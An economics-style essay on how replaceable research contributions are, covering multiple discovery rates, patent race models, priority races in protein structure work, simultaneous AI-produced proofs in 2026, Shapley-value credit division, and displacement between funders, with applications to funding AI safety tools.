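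The assumption fails if ideas differ in their rates, even if each idea's rate is constant. Suppose nine ideas in ten have a 1% yearly chance of a second discoverer and one in ten has a 15% chance. The average is 2.4%, within the range that the studies found. If every idea had that average rate, 62% would go unrepeated for 20 years. In the mixed case, 74% go unrepeated, because rivals soon repeat nearly all the popular ideas and the rest are ones that hardly anyone pursues. Clancy's 54% to 67% is thus probably too low for a typical idea and far too high for a popular one.

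A rising rate causes a more serious error. If Merton was right that discoveries become inevitable once their preconditions are in place, the rate is near zero before then and high afterwards. Suppose that for three years after a tool appears nobody else could have built it, perhaps because they lack some component, and that the rate then jumps to 0.5 a year. With a five-year deadline, the expected lead is about 4.3 years, compared with 1.8 if the rate had been 0.5 from the start. Surveys and deposits can't distinguish these cases well, because they record rivals who were active around the time of the actual discovery. Someone three years ahead of the preconditions has no such rivals, even if dozens would have appeared in the fourth year.

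### Science divided by war

A better test of what happens in the long run would separate two groups of scientists for years and compare what they find. Two conflicts separated scientists in roughly this way.

During the First World War, journals from enemy countries arrived more than a year late, and international conferences with speakers from both sides largely stopped. Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger found that the share of citations going to papers from the other side fell by 85%. Judging by titles, an American paper before 1914 resembled the closest German papers about as much as the closest American ones. American and German papers grew less similar each year of the war, and afterwards the gap stopped growing but did not fully close.

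If discoveries were inevitable, both camps should have kept making much the same ones. The comparison is crude, though. It shows that people worked on different topics, which doesn't establish that they failed to make each other's discoveries. The war itself also gave each side new problems to work on.

The Cold War separation lasted much longer. Borjas and Doran studied mathematics before and after the Soviet Union collapsed. Andrei Kolmogorov had built a school of probability theory in Moscow from the 1930s on, and a student of that school, Vladimir Arnold, founded symplectic topology. American mathematicians did much less in those areas than the size of their community would suggest. When contact resumed, they began citing Soviet work far more. The Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis had been stuck on a problem for 20 years and had asked everyone in America who might know how to solve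 it. Soviet mathematicians turned out to have done a lot of work on such problems.

If Soviet mathematicians had worked at a steady pace in complete isolation for 40 years, and Americans had repeated their results at the low rate of 2% to 3% a year, 58% to 69% of the Soviet results would still have been new to Americans at the end. At 10% a year, only about 23% would have been.

Borjas and Doran found large effects on mathematicians' careers, but American mathematicians did not publish many more papers after the Soviet Union collapsed, and their papers did not earn many more citations. The best Soviet ideas may have been crossing the Iron Curtain all along, or Americans may have found the best ones for themselves, which would fit the evidence from proteins. It is hard to say which explanation is closer to the truth. To decide, Clancy suggests taking the 100 most cited Soviet papers that never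 reached the West and counting how many had an American counterpart, which would tell us more than another list of simultaneous discoveries.

### Two companies, one theorem

In the autumn of 2026, AI systems at competing companies began to make the same mathematical discoveries at almost the same time. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed in 1999, held that every algorithm for the standard logic problem 3-SAT needs time that grows exponentially with the number of variables. In late October, OpenAI published a proof that the hypothesis is false. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) recounts how Anthropic then released its own refutation and two researchers outside the companies posted simpler versions, all by the Wednesday of that week.

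*A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that one of Anthropic's internal models found the core algorithm on 16 October without human input, and that OpenAI's work was independent. This makes the result an unusually well-documented Mertonian multiple. Without OpenAI's paper, the world would still have had the result, probably within weeks, because Anthropic's model had found it about ten days before OpenAI published. The outside proofs are not evidence of replaceability, because their authors were simplifying a result they had already seen.

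Another case came a month later, when Anthropic and OpenAI both proved the computer scientist Leslie Valiant's 1979 conjecture that two classes of algebraic problems, VP and VNP, are different. This amounts to saying that no reasonably short sequence of additions and multiplications can compute a quantity called the permanent of a large table of numbers. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) called Anthropic's proof the most important result of the year in its field. OpenAI released its own a few hours later, as Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, noted that the techniques look similar but that Anthropic's paper proves a stronger bound on how long the sequence must be. Someone who only needs to know that VP and VNP differ could use either proof.

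These cases are strong evidence against a constant rate of discovery. Mathematicians had been trying to settle Valiant's question for 47 years. If the chance of success had been about 2% in each of those years, the chance of a second, independent proof arriving within a day of the first would have been around one in 17,000. Evidently the rate had risen sharply for both companies at once, and the obvious cause is that their models had recently become good enough. This fits Merton's account, in which a discovery follows quickly in every place that has the means to make it, better than Simonton's.

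It is harder to establish how independent the discoveries were. Ione (1999), in the encyclopedia entry *Multiple Discovery*, stresses that continual exchange within the scientific community fosters discoveries. AI models at different companies likewise start from much the same published mathematics. Researchers can also hear rumours of each other's results. In September, OpenAI announced a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can break down. According to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026), OpenAI began its effort a week earlier, after its researchers heard that others had solved two of the Millennium Prize problems. It then put roughly 10,000 AI agents to work.

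Twelve hours before OpenAI's announcement, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had announced solutions to several closely related problems. Quanta Magazine reports that both teams relied heavily on earlier work by Diego Córdoba. Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI had heard of the pair's progress and adopted their method. Scientific American also reports that OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck denied this and said its model had independently solved one of the related problems by totally different means. In either case, OpenAI started work because it had heard that such problems were being solved. Without the rumour it might have started later, so the short gap between the announcements makes the first team look more replaceable than it was.

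To turn the autumn's coincidences into a rate, one would also need to know how many problems were solved by more than one company's model. Early that October, OpenAI had released solutions to 372 open problems in mathematics. *Open No More* (Fortnow, 2026) notes that these were under 10% of the problems its AI had attempted. It is unclear how many of the 372 another company's model had also solved, because a company that comes second on a minor problem has little reason to say so. The double discoveries that were widely heard about concern some of the best-known questions in mathematics, which companies have their own reasons to race for.

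Such questions are an extreme case of ideas that look important beforehand. Someone had already stated them precisely, experts agreed that they mattered, and a computer could check the answer. For these questions, the replacement rate in 2026 seems to be far higher than in any of the older studies, and a lead may last only days. The older studies remain a better guide where nobody has yet stated the problem, as may be the case for some conceptual frameworks.

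Many tools and testbeds fall somewhere between these extremes. Somebody first has to notice that researchers lack the tool, and after that the work is mostly engineering to a fairly clear specification. The rates from 1966 and from protein deposits come from a time when a rival needed months of human labour to finish, so they probably understate how quickly someone could now build a tool once its purpose is public. A funder that describes a missing testbed in detail in a call for proposals also raises the replacement rate of whichever proposal wins, because every capable group learns that somebody thinks the testbed is important.

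## Races and duplicated effort

The replacement rate depends on how many other teams are trying to build the same thing and how much effort they put in. Economists study both with models of a patent race, in which several firms pursue one invention and the first to succeed takes the whole reward. Scientists run similar races for priority, the credit for publishing first. Economists use the models to explain why several teams so often work on the same problem, and when that is wasteful.

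### What the fifth team adds

Loury (1979), in *Market Structure and Innovation*, modeled n identical firms that each pay a sum at the start for a constant rate of success, h. A firm's chance of finishing in the next month is therefore the same whether it started last week or five years ago. Paying more buys a higher h, although beyond some point each extra dollar adds less. The firms work independently, so their rates add up to nh. The expected wait for the first success is 1/(nh), and each firm has a one in n chance of winning.

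Suppose h is 0.2 a year, so that a team on its own would need five years on average. The first success would take an average of 1.25 years with four teams and one year with five, so the fifth team brings the invention forward by a quarter of a year. It also has a one-in-five chance of winning the whole prize. If the prize is worth ten years of the invention's benefits, the fifth team expects to win two years' worth, eight times what it adds.

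The fifth team's expected winnings come entirely from the other four teams, whose expected winnings fall from 2.5 years' worth each to 2. The fifth team has no reason to count that loss, and the teams that joined before it had no reason to count the losses they caused.

| Teams in the race | Expected wait | Years of benefit the last team to join expects to win | Years of benefit it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
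| 2 | 2.5 years | 5 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 1.7 years | 3.3 | 0.83 |
| 4 | 1.25 years | 2.5 | 0.42 |
| 5 | 1 year | 2 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.5 years | 1 | 0.06 |

Now suppose that taking part costs each team the equivalent of one year of benefits. A third team would add only 0.83 years of benefits to the world, which is less than it costs. But teams still expect to gain by joining until there are ten, when each expects to win exactly what it spends. Ten teams would finish two years sooner than two teams, at an extra cost of eight years of benefits. The ten teams together spend as much as the prize is worth, which economists call rent dissipation.

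In Loury's model, each firm spends more on research than would be best for everyone given the number of firms, and too many firms enter. *Rivalry and the Excessive Allocation of Resources to Research* adds that too many firms can enter even when each does less research than it should, so a field can have too many teams that are all too small.

Loury also concluded that firms spend less when they have more rivals, although the first success still comes sooner. Lee and Wilde (1980), in *Market Structure and Innovation: A Reformulation*, changed one assumption, so that firms pay a fixed cost at the start and then running costs until somebody wins, and found that each firm works harder when it has more rivals. In both models, firms spend too much and too many firms enter.

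How much duplication wastes also depends on the kind of effort involved. Five teams working for one year do five team-years of work, the same as a single team would do in its expected five years. If teams could start without any up-front effort and stop the moment a rival succeeded, extra teams would deliver the result sooner for the same total effort. The waste in the example comes from effort that a team can't recover, such as learning the subject. In practice, waste also comes from work that continues after a rival has finished without announcing it.

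Dasgupta and Stiglitz (1980), in *Uncertainty, Industrial Structure, and the Speed of R&D*, found that competition in research can push innovation past the level that is best for society, making research too fast and too cautious.

### The winner's lead

When one of the five teams wins, the other four still have a combined success rate of 0.8 a year, so a substitute would have arrived 1.25 years later on average. Before the race, each team had a 20% chance of winning, so its expected speed-up was 20% of 1.25 years, the same quarter of a year calculated earlier. The speed-up correctly credited to the winner after the race is therefore five times the speed-up correctly forecast for any one team beforehand.

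This suggests estimating a replacement rate by listing the other teams that were trying to get the same result and adding up their rates. With four rivals at 0.2 each and a deadline five years away, the tool that saves 20% of a project's work brings the result forward by 2.9 months.

The sum is approximate, because the rivals would have behaved differently if the winner had not entered. In Loury's model, each would have spent more, so a substitute would have come sooner than the sum implies. In Lee and Wilde's model, each would have spent less, so it would have come later.

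A more basic limitation is that past work doesn't improve a team's chances in these models, so no team can pull ahead. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* drops that assumption and finds that a follower only slightly behind the leader will still give up unless it can jump ahead. Developing a tool in a public code repository shows rivals how far along it is. If they give up early, it will look as though nobody else was building the tool, even though its author was only slightly ahead.

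### Benefits the winner cannot capture

If the prize is instead small compared with the benefits, too few teams may enter. Suppose the winner receives half a year's worth of benefit and entering costs one year's worth. Nobody would enter, although two teams would have been worth having. In general, the last team to join expects to win V × h × (n − 1) times as much as it adds, where V is the prize in years of benefit and n is the number of teams. It expects to win 8 times what it adds with a prize of ten years and five teams, but only a tenth of what it adds with a prize of half a year and two teams.

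For company research as a whole, the evidence suggests that firms' rewards are too small. *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry* (Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen, 2013) separates two effects that one firm's research has on others. Firms that use similar technologies learn from it, while firms that sell competing products lose business. Using changes in federal and state tax incentives to estimate causal effects, the paper finds that the learning effect is larger, and that the gross return to society from research is at least twice the firm's own return.

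Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen (2018), in *Have R&D Spillovers Changed?*, repeated the analysis with data up to 2015. They used patents to measure how close firms were in technology, and sales by industry to measure how directly they competed. An extra dollar of research returned 57.7% to society and 13.6% to the firm. The social return had risen from about three times the private return to about four times. *The Social Returns to Public R&D* also reports large social returns for government-funded research.

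A field can have too little research overall and still have too many people on its most popular problems. *On the Direction of Innovation* (Hopenhayn and Squintani, 2021) models a fixed number of researchers choosing between problems. Suppose there are two researchers and two problems. One researcher has a 50% chance of solving either problem, and two on the same problem have a 75% chance. Solving the popular problem is worth 1.6 and solving the other is worth 1. If the researchers split up, the expected value is 0.8 + 0.5 = 1.3. If both take the popular problem, it is 0.75 × 1.6 = 1.2. But each researcher expects half of that, 0.6, from sharing the popular problem and only 0.5 from switching to the other, so both choose the popular one.

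Over time the losses can be much greater. When someone solves a popular problem, everyone else working on it has to spend resources moving to a new one. Researchers also hurry to solve good problems that could have waited. Patents don't help, because they assign ownership only after someone finds the solution. Hopenhayn and Squintani suggest subsidising the less profitable or less feasible lines of research instead. They also note that a crowded line of research need not be important, since it may offer small, easy advances.

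### Taking different routes

Dasgupta and Maskin argued in *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios* (1987) that "parallelism need not imply waste". Any one approach may fail, so it is worth having several. How much a second team adds depends on whether it would fail for the same reasons as the first.

Suppose two teams each have a 50% chance of success. If they use the same method and would succeed or fail together, the chance that at least one succeeds is still 50%, so the second team adds nothing. If their methods are independent, the chance is 75%. If exactly one of two methods can work, nobody knows which, and each team tries a different one, the chance is 100%.

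A winner-takes-all prize draws teams towards the same method. Suppose two teams use the same method, which has a 50% chance of working. Each team then expects 25% of the prize's value. If one switches to an independent method that is equally likely to work, the chance that at least one method works rises to 75%, and each team expects 37.5%. The world gains 25 points, but the team that switched gains only 12.5, because its rival gets the rest. If switching costs 15% of the prize, the team won't switch, although the world would gain from it.

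Dasgupta and Maskin also concluded that competition makes research too fast and too risky. Dasgupta and Stiglitz agree about speed but disagree about risk. Later work has weakened the conclusion about similarity. In *The road not taken*, the variety of approaches and the amount of duplication can each be too low, optimal or too high, and stronger competition can lead firms to specialise and duplicate less.

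When rival groups use similar methods, adding up their rates of success overestimates how replaceable a project is. For example, five groups might all plan to build a testbed on the same forthcoming open model. If the developer cancels the model, all five fail and there is no substitute. A team that doesn't depend on that model contributes much more than the number of rivals suggests.

Dasgupta and Maskin point out that counts of multiple discovery understate duplicated effort, because failed attempts are mostly missing from the historical record. They also cite an estimate from a history of the transistor that, by the end of 1947, perhaps 25 organisations could have made one just from knowing that it was possible. Most of them were not in the race beforehand, so a count of rivals before the discovery would miss them. But being able to copy the transistor does not show that they would soon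 have made it on their own.

### What losing costs a scientist

A scientist who comes second may still publish, so a priority race isn't necessarily winner-takes-all. Measuring what scientists lose by coming second is difficult because they often abandon their projects, which then never appear in publication data. *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2025) avoids this problem by using the Protein Data Bank, which is also the source of the finding that two teams independently solve about 3% of proteins.

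Hill and Stein compared teams that had each deposited a structure before the other's became public, so the losing team would have been first without its rival. They found 1,611 such races between 1999 and 2017, involving about 5% of all projects. A team's experience and its university's prestige did little to predict who won, which makes it more likely that the differences between winners and losers came from the order of publication.

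Losing teams were only 2.6% less likely to publish, but nearly 20% less likely to appear in a top-ten journal. Their papers received 21% fewer citations than the winners' papers, or 44% of the pair's total. Most of this gap was due to the journals the papers appeared in, and it shrank to 4% when Hill and Stein controlled for journal.

The effect on careers lasted longer. Scientists on losing teams received 20% fewer citations to their later work, and newcomers among them received 34% fewer. Reputation also affected how citations were split. A well-known laboratory that beat an obscure one received 65% of the citations, while an obscure laboratory that beat a well-known one received 46%.

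A loser who keeps 44% has less reason to hurry than one who gets nothing. But a mild penalty also makes joining a crowded race more attractive, since finishing second still brings much of the reward. It could therefore reduce rushing without reducing duplication.

However, scientists act on the penalty they expect for publishing second. Hill and Stein surveyed 822 structural biologists, who on average expected to lose 59% of their citations if a rival published first. The biologists estimated a 27% chance of this happening between submission and publication, but the data showed about 3%. People with those beliefs will rush more than the real rewards justify.

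Teams that lost earlier, after collecting their data but before depositing a structure, took 1.4 years longer to go from data to deposit than teams that lost after depositing. In that time they tended to add further structures, write more about what the protein does, and build on the winner's result. So the loser may produce something the winner did not, even when both teams start on the same problem. A counterfactual that removes the winner should also remove whatever the loser did instead.

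### Rushed work

In a companion paper, *Race to the Bottom* (2025), Hill and Stein asked whether racing lowers the quality of research. In their model, a scientist chooses how long to let a project mature. Waiting improves the result but gives rivals more time to publish first. Important projects attract more rivals, so the model predicts that scientists will rush those most.

Structural biology allows a test of this because it has objective measures of how well a protein model fits the experimental data. Hill and Stein again used predicted citations to rank proteins by importance. Proteins at the 90th percentile were 60% more likely to be in a race than those at the 10th. Teams finished them more than two months faster, and the quality of the models was about 0.7 standard deviations lower.

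Work on important proteins might be of lower quality because those proteins are harder to solve, but controlling for complexity changed the results very little. A comparison with structural genomics groups is a better check. The US government funds these groups to deposit a wide variety of structures, partly to make later discoveries easier. They have less to gain from being first, since only about 20% of their structures ever appear in a journal article, against more than 80% for other scientists. If difficulty explained the poor quality, quality should have fallen as much for these groups as for other scientists when they worked on important proteins. It fell less, which is consistent with competition being a cause.

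Hill and Stein also ran an experiment with researchers from several fields, randomly varying how competitive a hypothetical project seemed. Researchers said they would work faster and do fewer quality checks when they expected more competition.

Later teams eventually recovered most of the lost quality, but usually had to run a new experiment to do it. Hill and Stein estimate that this extra work has cost $2.3 billion to $6.6 billion since 1971, at about $120,000 per structure. If research tools follow the same pattern, measuring the speed-up by the date of the first release would overstate it. If a testbed comes out two months early and its users then spend six months finding its mistakes, they may get their results later than if they had waited for a better one.

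### Prizes in AI safety

The race models assume that the winner can collect a worthwhile reward, and Hopenhayn and Squintani also assume that it is the same fraction of every problem's value. AI safety tools probably fit neither assumption. Developers usually give them away, and a paper reporting a striking result tends to bring more credit than the software that made it possible. If so, the models imply that too many teams will pursue headline results and too few will build tools. Maintenance should suffer most, because nobody can be first to keep a library working, and releasing a new library brings more credit than repairing an old one.

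The evidence for crowding comes from other fields. Hill and Stein measured it for proteins, and the matching proofs that AI companies published in autumn 2026 suggest something similar for famous mathematical problems. The claim that teams also crowd onto headline safety results is an inference, though a natural one where the results are easy to recognise as important.

A few accounts from within AI safety suggest that tools are neglected. Nanda found little open software for examining models, and researchers comparing auditing methods had only a handful of suitable test models before AuditBench. But both accounts come from people who went on to fill the gap, and researchers who looked for a tool and found one had no reason to write about it. The prediction that maintenance is neglected has less direct support. Hopenhayn and Squintani's model treats a problem as finished once somebody solves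 it and leaves out maintenance, so the prediction depends on the added assumption that repairs earn little credit.

The pattern may also be weaker than the models imply. Many people enter AI safety because they want the problem solved. A team that cares only about the outcome would weigh its own effort and spending against the quarter of a year that it adds, ignore the two years' worth that it might win, and stay out of the race. In practice, though, such teams also need grants and jobs, which depend on credit. Companies can benefit from a tool without releasing it, as Anthropic did with Garçon, so a low public reward may lead to several private copies rather than no tool. A new testbed often comes with a paper that others can cite, which would make building one more rewarding than maintaining it and could leave a field with several abandoned testbeds and no good one.

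The structural genomics groups are the closest example of a remedy in this evidence. They did enabling research on salaries that did not depend on being first, and the quality of their work fell less on the most important proteins than that of other groups. A funder could pay maintainers on the same terms, though the comparison shows only that such groups do more careful work, not how many maintainers a field needs.

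If the prediction is right, a neglected tool can be worth considerably more than a popular one that saves the same amount of work. With the 20% saving and five-year deadline used earlier, a tool with four active rivals brings the result forward by 2.9 months, compared with 9.4 months for one with a replacement rate of 0.1 a year. But a tool may also have no rivals because nobody needs it, in which case it saves no work. A funder can look for evidence of need in what researchers do without the tool. If several groups have written their own rough scripts for the same job, they need the tool, and probably nobody has released one because there is little reward for doing so.

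## Dividing credit among several contributors

The estimates so far cover one tool at a time, but most research results need several contributions. Estimating the value of each contribution by considering what would have happened without it may give values that add up to far more than the result was worth, or to zero.

### Claims that don't add up

Nuño Sempere's 2019 essay *Shapley values* gives the example of Isaac Newton and Gottfried Leibniz, who invented calculus at roughly the same time. If either man had not invented it, the world would still have had it from the other, so each one's counterfactual impact is almost zero. Whoever was ahead did bring calculus forward by the gap between them, but that is a tiny part of what calculus is worth. Adding the two impacts would imply that the two men contributed almost nothing.

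In the other example, two donors, Alice and Bob, have $1,000 each. Project P costs $2,000 and would do 15 units of good. Projects Q and R cost $1,000 each and would do 10 units each. If both donors fund P, each can truthfully claim that 15 units would have been lost without them, so their claims total 30 units for a project that does 15. If Alice funds Q and Bob funds R, each can claim only 10 units, although together they do 20. So if each donor wants the largest counterfactual impact and expects the other to fund P, both will fund P and do 5 units less good than they could have.

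Double counting also distorts costs. Suppose that saving a life takes a charity, an evaluator who researches the charity, a philosopher who makes it known and a donor, and that each of them spends $5,000. Each can report a life saved for $5,000, but saving another one costs $20,000. Dividing each party's claimed impact by the number of parties would correct this case, but not the case of calculus, where each inventor's counterfactual impact is zero and remains zero when divided.

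### Averaging over orders of arrival

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way of dividing a total that handles both cases. Imagine the contributors arriving one at a time in a random order. Credit each with whatever the total gains at the moment they arrive, then average over all possible orders. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, called the answer a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random". For contributor i among n contributors, it is

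Shapley value of i = sum over all groups S without i of [s! × (n − s − 1)! / n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

where

- v(S) is the value that group S would produce without anyone else;
- s is the number of members in S;
- s! is the number of orders in which s members can arrive, so 3! is 3 × 2 × 1, or 6 (and 0! is 1).

The first bracket is the fraction of orders in which exactly the members of S are present when i arrives. The second is what i adds at that moment.

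Sempere notes that only this formula meets a few simple requirements. The shares must add up to the total, interchangeable contributors must get equal shares, and a contributor who never adds anything must get nothing. *DU-Shapley* (2023), a paper on valuing datasets, states the remaining requirement, that when two games are added together, a contributor's value must equal the sum of their values in each. Under this formula, Newton and Leibniz each get half the credit for calculus. Alice and Bob each get 7.5 units if they fund P, and 10 if they fund Q and R.

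Suppose a research result worth 12 units needs a software library, a dataset and a team, and no two of them can produce anything without the third. The library adds value only to the group made up of the dataset and the team. That group has two members, so the first bracket is 2! × 0! / 3!, or one third, and the library's share is 4. The same calculation gives the dataset and the team 4 each.

Suppose a second library does the job equally well. Library A now adds something only if the dataset and the team have both arrived and library B has not. This happens in 2! × 1! / 4!, or one twelfth, of the possible orders of arrival, so each library gets 1 of the 12 units. The dataset and the team split the remaining 10.

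| Party | Counterfactual impact, one library | Shapley value, one library | Counterfactual impact, two libraries | Shapley value, two libraries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Library A | 12 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Library B | – | – | 0 | 1 |
| Dataset | 12 | 4 | 12 | 5 |
| Team | 12 | 4 | 12 | 5 |
| Sum | 36 | 12 | 24 | 12 |

The duplicate cuts library A's credit by three quarters. Of the 3 units it loses, library B gets one, and the dataset and the team, which nobody can replace, get one each. Sempere finds the same pattern in hiring. If one post produces 100 units and three qualified applicants would otherwise be idle, the organisation's Shapley value is 75 and each applicant's is 8.33, including the two who don't get the job.

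Whether to credit people who did nothing matters for research tools, because the substitute for a tool is usually something nobody has written yet. Suppose that without library A, someone would have written library B later, in time for a result worth 9 units instead of 12. Library A's counterfactual impact is then 3 units. If we count B's would-be author as a contributor, the Shapley values are 1.75 for library A, 0.75 for that author, and 4.75 each for the dataset and the team. If we treat B as something that would have happened anyway, library A gets 1, and the dataset and the team get 5.5 each. The second method seems better for a prize, since it rewards only people who did the work. It is also simple to interpret, because the three parties share equally the 3 units that depended on library A, and the dataset and the team split the other 9 evenly.

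### When the other donor has already paid

Sempere goes further and recommends choosing actions by their Shapley value. For Alice and Bob, this works if neither has decided yet. Each compares 7.5 units with 10, so they fund Q and R, which together do 20 units of good. But suppose Bob has already given $1,000 to P and can't get it back. Alice can complete P, which does 15 units of good, or fund Q, which does 10 and leaves P unfinished. If she still compares 7.5 with 10, she funds Q and does 5 fewer units of good than if she had completed P.

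Derek Parfit made a similar argument in 1984 against dividing the lives saved by the number of rescuers. In one of his cases, which Carter retells in *Dilemmas*, a hundred trapped miners will die unless four particular people stand on a platform, but one of the four could instead save fifty other people alone. An equal share of the miners is 25 lives, which is fewer than fifty, so a rescuer who goes by equal shares leaves and the hundred miners die. In Parfit's other case, a fifth person will take the rescuer's place if the rescuer goes elsewhere to save ten people. An equal share among the five is 20 lives, which is more than ten, so the rescuer stays, no more miners are saved, and the ten die. Since the rescuers are interchangeable, their Shapley values are the same as these equal shares. A programmer whose tool somebody else would finish next month is in much the same position as the rescuer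 with a stand-in.

One reply is to apply Shapley values only among people whose choices are still open. Once Bob has paid, Alice is the only one deciding, so her Shapley value equals her counterfactual impact and she correctly counts 15 for P. But it is hard to know which choices are settled. A large funder that has committed this year's money may adjust next year's after seeing what others did, so treating its spending as fixed could be a mistake over several years.

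Another reply is to use Shapley values for credit and counterfactuals for decisions. *Everyone's Making This Obvious Mistake All The Time* (2026) defends counterfactuals as the rule for decisions, and a reader's comment on it adds that sharing out a fixed amount of credit is a separate task. The essay also answers the worry about coordination, arguing that each person must consider how the others would react. Suppose each of the four people on the platform could save fifty others alone, so that splitting up would save 200 people instead of 100. If one refusal would make the other three leave as well, refusing saves 200 people, so counterfactual reasoning recommends it. If the others would stay regardless, joining them is right, because leaving would save only fifty.

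Each person then chooses correctly given what the others will do. But if each of the four believes the others will stay, they will all stay and save 100 people when they could have saved 200. To avoid that, they have to talk and compare plans for the whole group, as Alice and Bob could do in one phone call.

The case of the two libraries suggests that the total is not always as large as possible when everyone maximises their Shapley value per dollar, though Sempere argues informally that it is. Suppose each library's author could instead have done other work worth 0.5 units. Writing a library gives each of them a Shapley value of 1, so both write one, and the total is 12. If one had written a library and the other had done the alternative work, the total would have been 12.5. They could have avoided this loss too by talking to each other.

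### Who counts as one contributor

A contributor's Shapley value depends on how the parties are listed. In Sempere's illustration, an Indian state of 10 million people spends $60 million and vaccinates 30% of them. A charity then spends $100,000 on reminders, and the rate rises to 35%. If the government is one party, the charity's Shapley value is half of the extra 500,000 vaccinations, or 250,000, at 40 cents each. If the government is ten agencies, all of them necessary, the charity's share is one eleventh, or about 45,000, at $2.20 each. The charity's counterfactual impact is 500,000 vaccinations in both cases.

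Contributors can increase their Shapley share by splitting into several parties. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution*, study payments to people who supply training data. If two suppliers are both essential, each gets half. If one of them registers as two suppliers, each holding an essential part of the data, there are three essential parties and that person collects two thirds. They prove that no method can give every registered party its exact Shapley value and also prevent people from gaining by splitting up. In the research example, the library's developers could raise their share from 4 units to 6 by listing the part that loads models as a separate project.

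Splitting a contributor into parts raises the combined share when the parts need each other and lowers it when they can replace each other. Libraries A and B get 2 units between them as separate parties. If one organisation owned both and acted as a single party, it would be as essential as the dataset and the team, and would get 4. *The Shapley group value* (2014) defines a group's value this way, by merging its members into a single player and recalculating.

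Burnat and Davidson suggest merging contributions that evidence shows to be copies or near-copies, but this can't detect someone who splits their data into two parts that don't overlap. For open-source research, the owners are usually public, and the harder problem is deciding which contributors to count. If the people who made the underlying model and the programming language also count, and each is essential, the library's share shrinks with every party added, falling to 1.2 units with ten essential parties.

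### Estimating the shares in practice

The formula also needs a value for every group that could have formed, including those that never did. Three parties form eight groups (counting the empty one) and twenty form more than a million, but the main obstacle is finding the groups' values. Côté and Steuwer (2022), in *Better vaguely right than precisely wrong in effective altruism*, explain that a farmer who knows it takes exactly two workers to lift a rock can calculate each worker's Shapley value, while a charity trying to end a harmful custom doesn't know how many people must abandon it before everyone else follows. *From Citations to Contributions* (2026), which tries to score what earlier work contributed to a research article, rejects a direct calculation for a similar reason. Researchers write a paper once, with one set of references, and nobody can rerun the process with some of those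 references removed.

*Deep Funding*, by Yeung, Lesaege and Mehta, describes a scheme that relies on human judgement instead. The scheme is for funding the software behind Ethereum, a cryptocurrency network, and it uses a map of projects and the software each one uses. Each project keeps a share of the credit for its own work and passes the rest to the software it uses, in proportions that add up to 1. The web browser Brave might keep only 0.2, for example, because its developers built it on Google's Chromium. Traders and AI models bet on what a jury would decide, and a jury checks some of the answers.

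*deepfunding jury analysis* (2025) covers 611 comparisons by 51 jurors and reports 89% agreement when the projects were unlike each other and 63% when they were similar, where chance agreement would be 50%. The shares also aren't Shapley values. A juror asked how important Chromium is to Brave may well give the same answer whether or not Brave's developers could have used a different browser engine, but Chromium's replaceability depends on whether they could.

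### Choosing a measure

Someone deciding whether to build a tool should estimate its counterfactual value, accounting for any substitute that others are likely to produce. In the two-library example, writing library B would add nothing, however much credit it might later receive.

A funder deciding on one grant should also use the counterfactual if other people's money is already committed. If other funders are still deciding, it should compare joint plans with them. To find out what its own grants achieved together, it should imagine removing them all at once. A funder that paid for the library, the dataset and the team produced 12 units, not the 36 it would get by adding up the three grant reports. The later question of what happens when one funder's money displaces another's is also counterfactual, though Sempere has applied Shapley values to it in a bednet example.

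A retrospective evaluator may need to estimate whether the result would have come later without library A, or to divide a fixed prize or budget among the people who produced it. The first task calls for a counterfactual estimate, which is a delay worth 3 units in the version with a late substitute. The second calls for shares that add up to the total, such as Shapley values, and library A's share is 1 unit. A prize that paid each contributor their counterfactual impact would owe 36 units for a result worth 12 when there was one library, and would pay neither library's author anything when there were two.

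## When one funder's grant displaces another's

In estimating what an extra dollar buys, Cotton-Barratt assumed that other funders would not change their plans in response. In practice they often do. Suppose the Against Malaria Foundation (AMF), a charity that pays for bednets, commits $1 million to a distribution. If AMF had given nothing, DFID, then Britain's aid department, would have given $500,000. Because AMF is paying, DFID spends that money on something else.

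*The counterfactual impact of agents acting in concert* uses this example, which it credits to James Snowden, to argue that AMF's grant should be compared with a world in which DFID does what it would have done without AMF. AMF's impact is then $1 million of nets, minus the $500,000 of nets that DFID would have bought, plus whatever good DFID did with its $500,000. A common mistake is to imagine a world without AMF's grant but leave everyone else's spending as it actually was.

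### The net effect of a grant

The same reasoning works for any grant. Let

- G be the size of the grant;
- φ be the share of it that another funder would have paid;
- v be the good that the other funder's freed money does per dollar, as a fraction of what a dollar does in the project.

Without the grant, the project would have received φG. With it, the project receives G, and the other funder spends φG elsewhere, which does as much good as v × φG spent on the project. The difference is

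net effect = G + vφG − φG = G·(1 − φ(1 − v))

In the bednet example φ is 0.5. Sempere's essay *Shapley values* supposes that DFID's other project does half as much good per dollar, so v is also 0.5. The net effect is $1 million × (1 − 0.5 × 0.5), or $750,000. (AMF's Shapley value, which Sempere also calculates, is $875,000.)

If nobody else would have paid, or if the freed money does just as much good elsewhere, the grant keeps its full value. It is worth nothing only if another funder would have paid for everything and wastes the money it saves. If the other funder finds a better use for the money, v is above 1 and displacement makes the grant more valuable.

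In *The fungibility question* (2024), GiveWell estimates both quantities for a programme that gives children malaria medicine during the rainy season. Its researchers thought there was a 20% chance in Sokoto State, Nigeria, and a 65% chance in Togo that one of the two largest malaria funders would have paid if GiveWell had not. They estimated that those funders' money would do about 14% as much good elsewhere. A million dollars from GiveWell is therefore worth about $830,000 in Sokoto and $440,000 in Togo.

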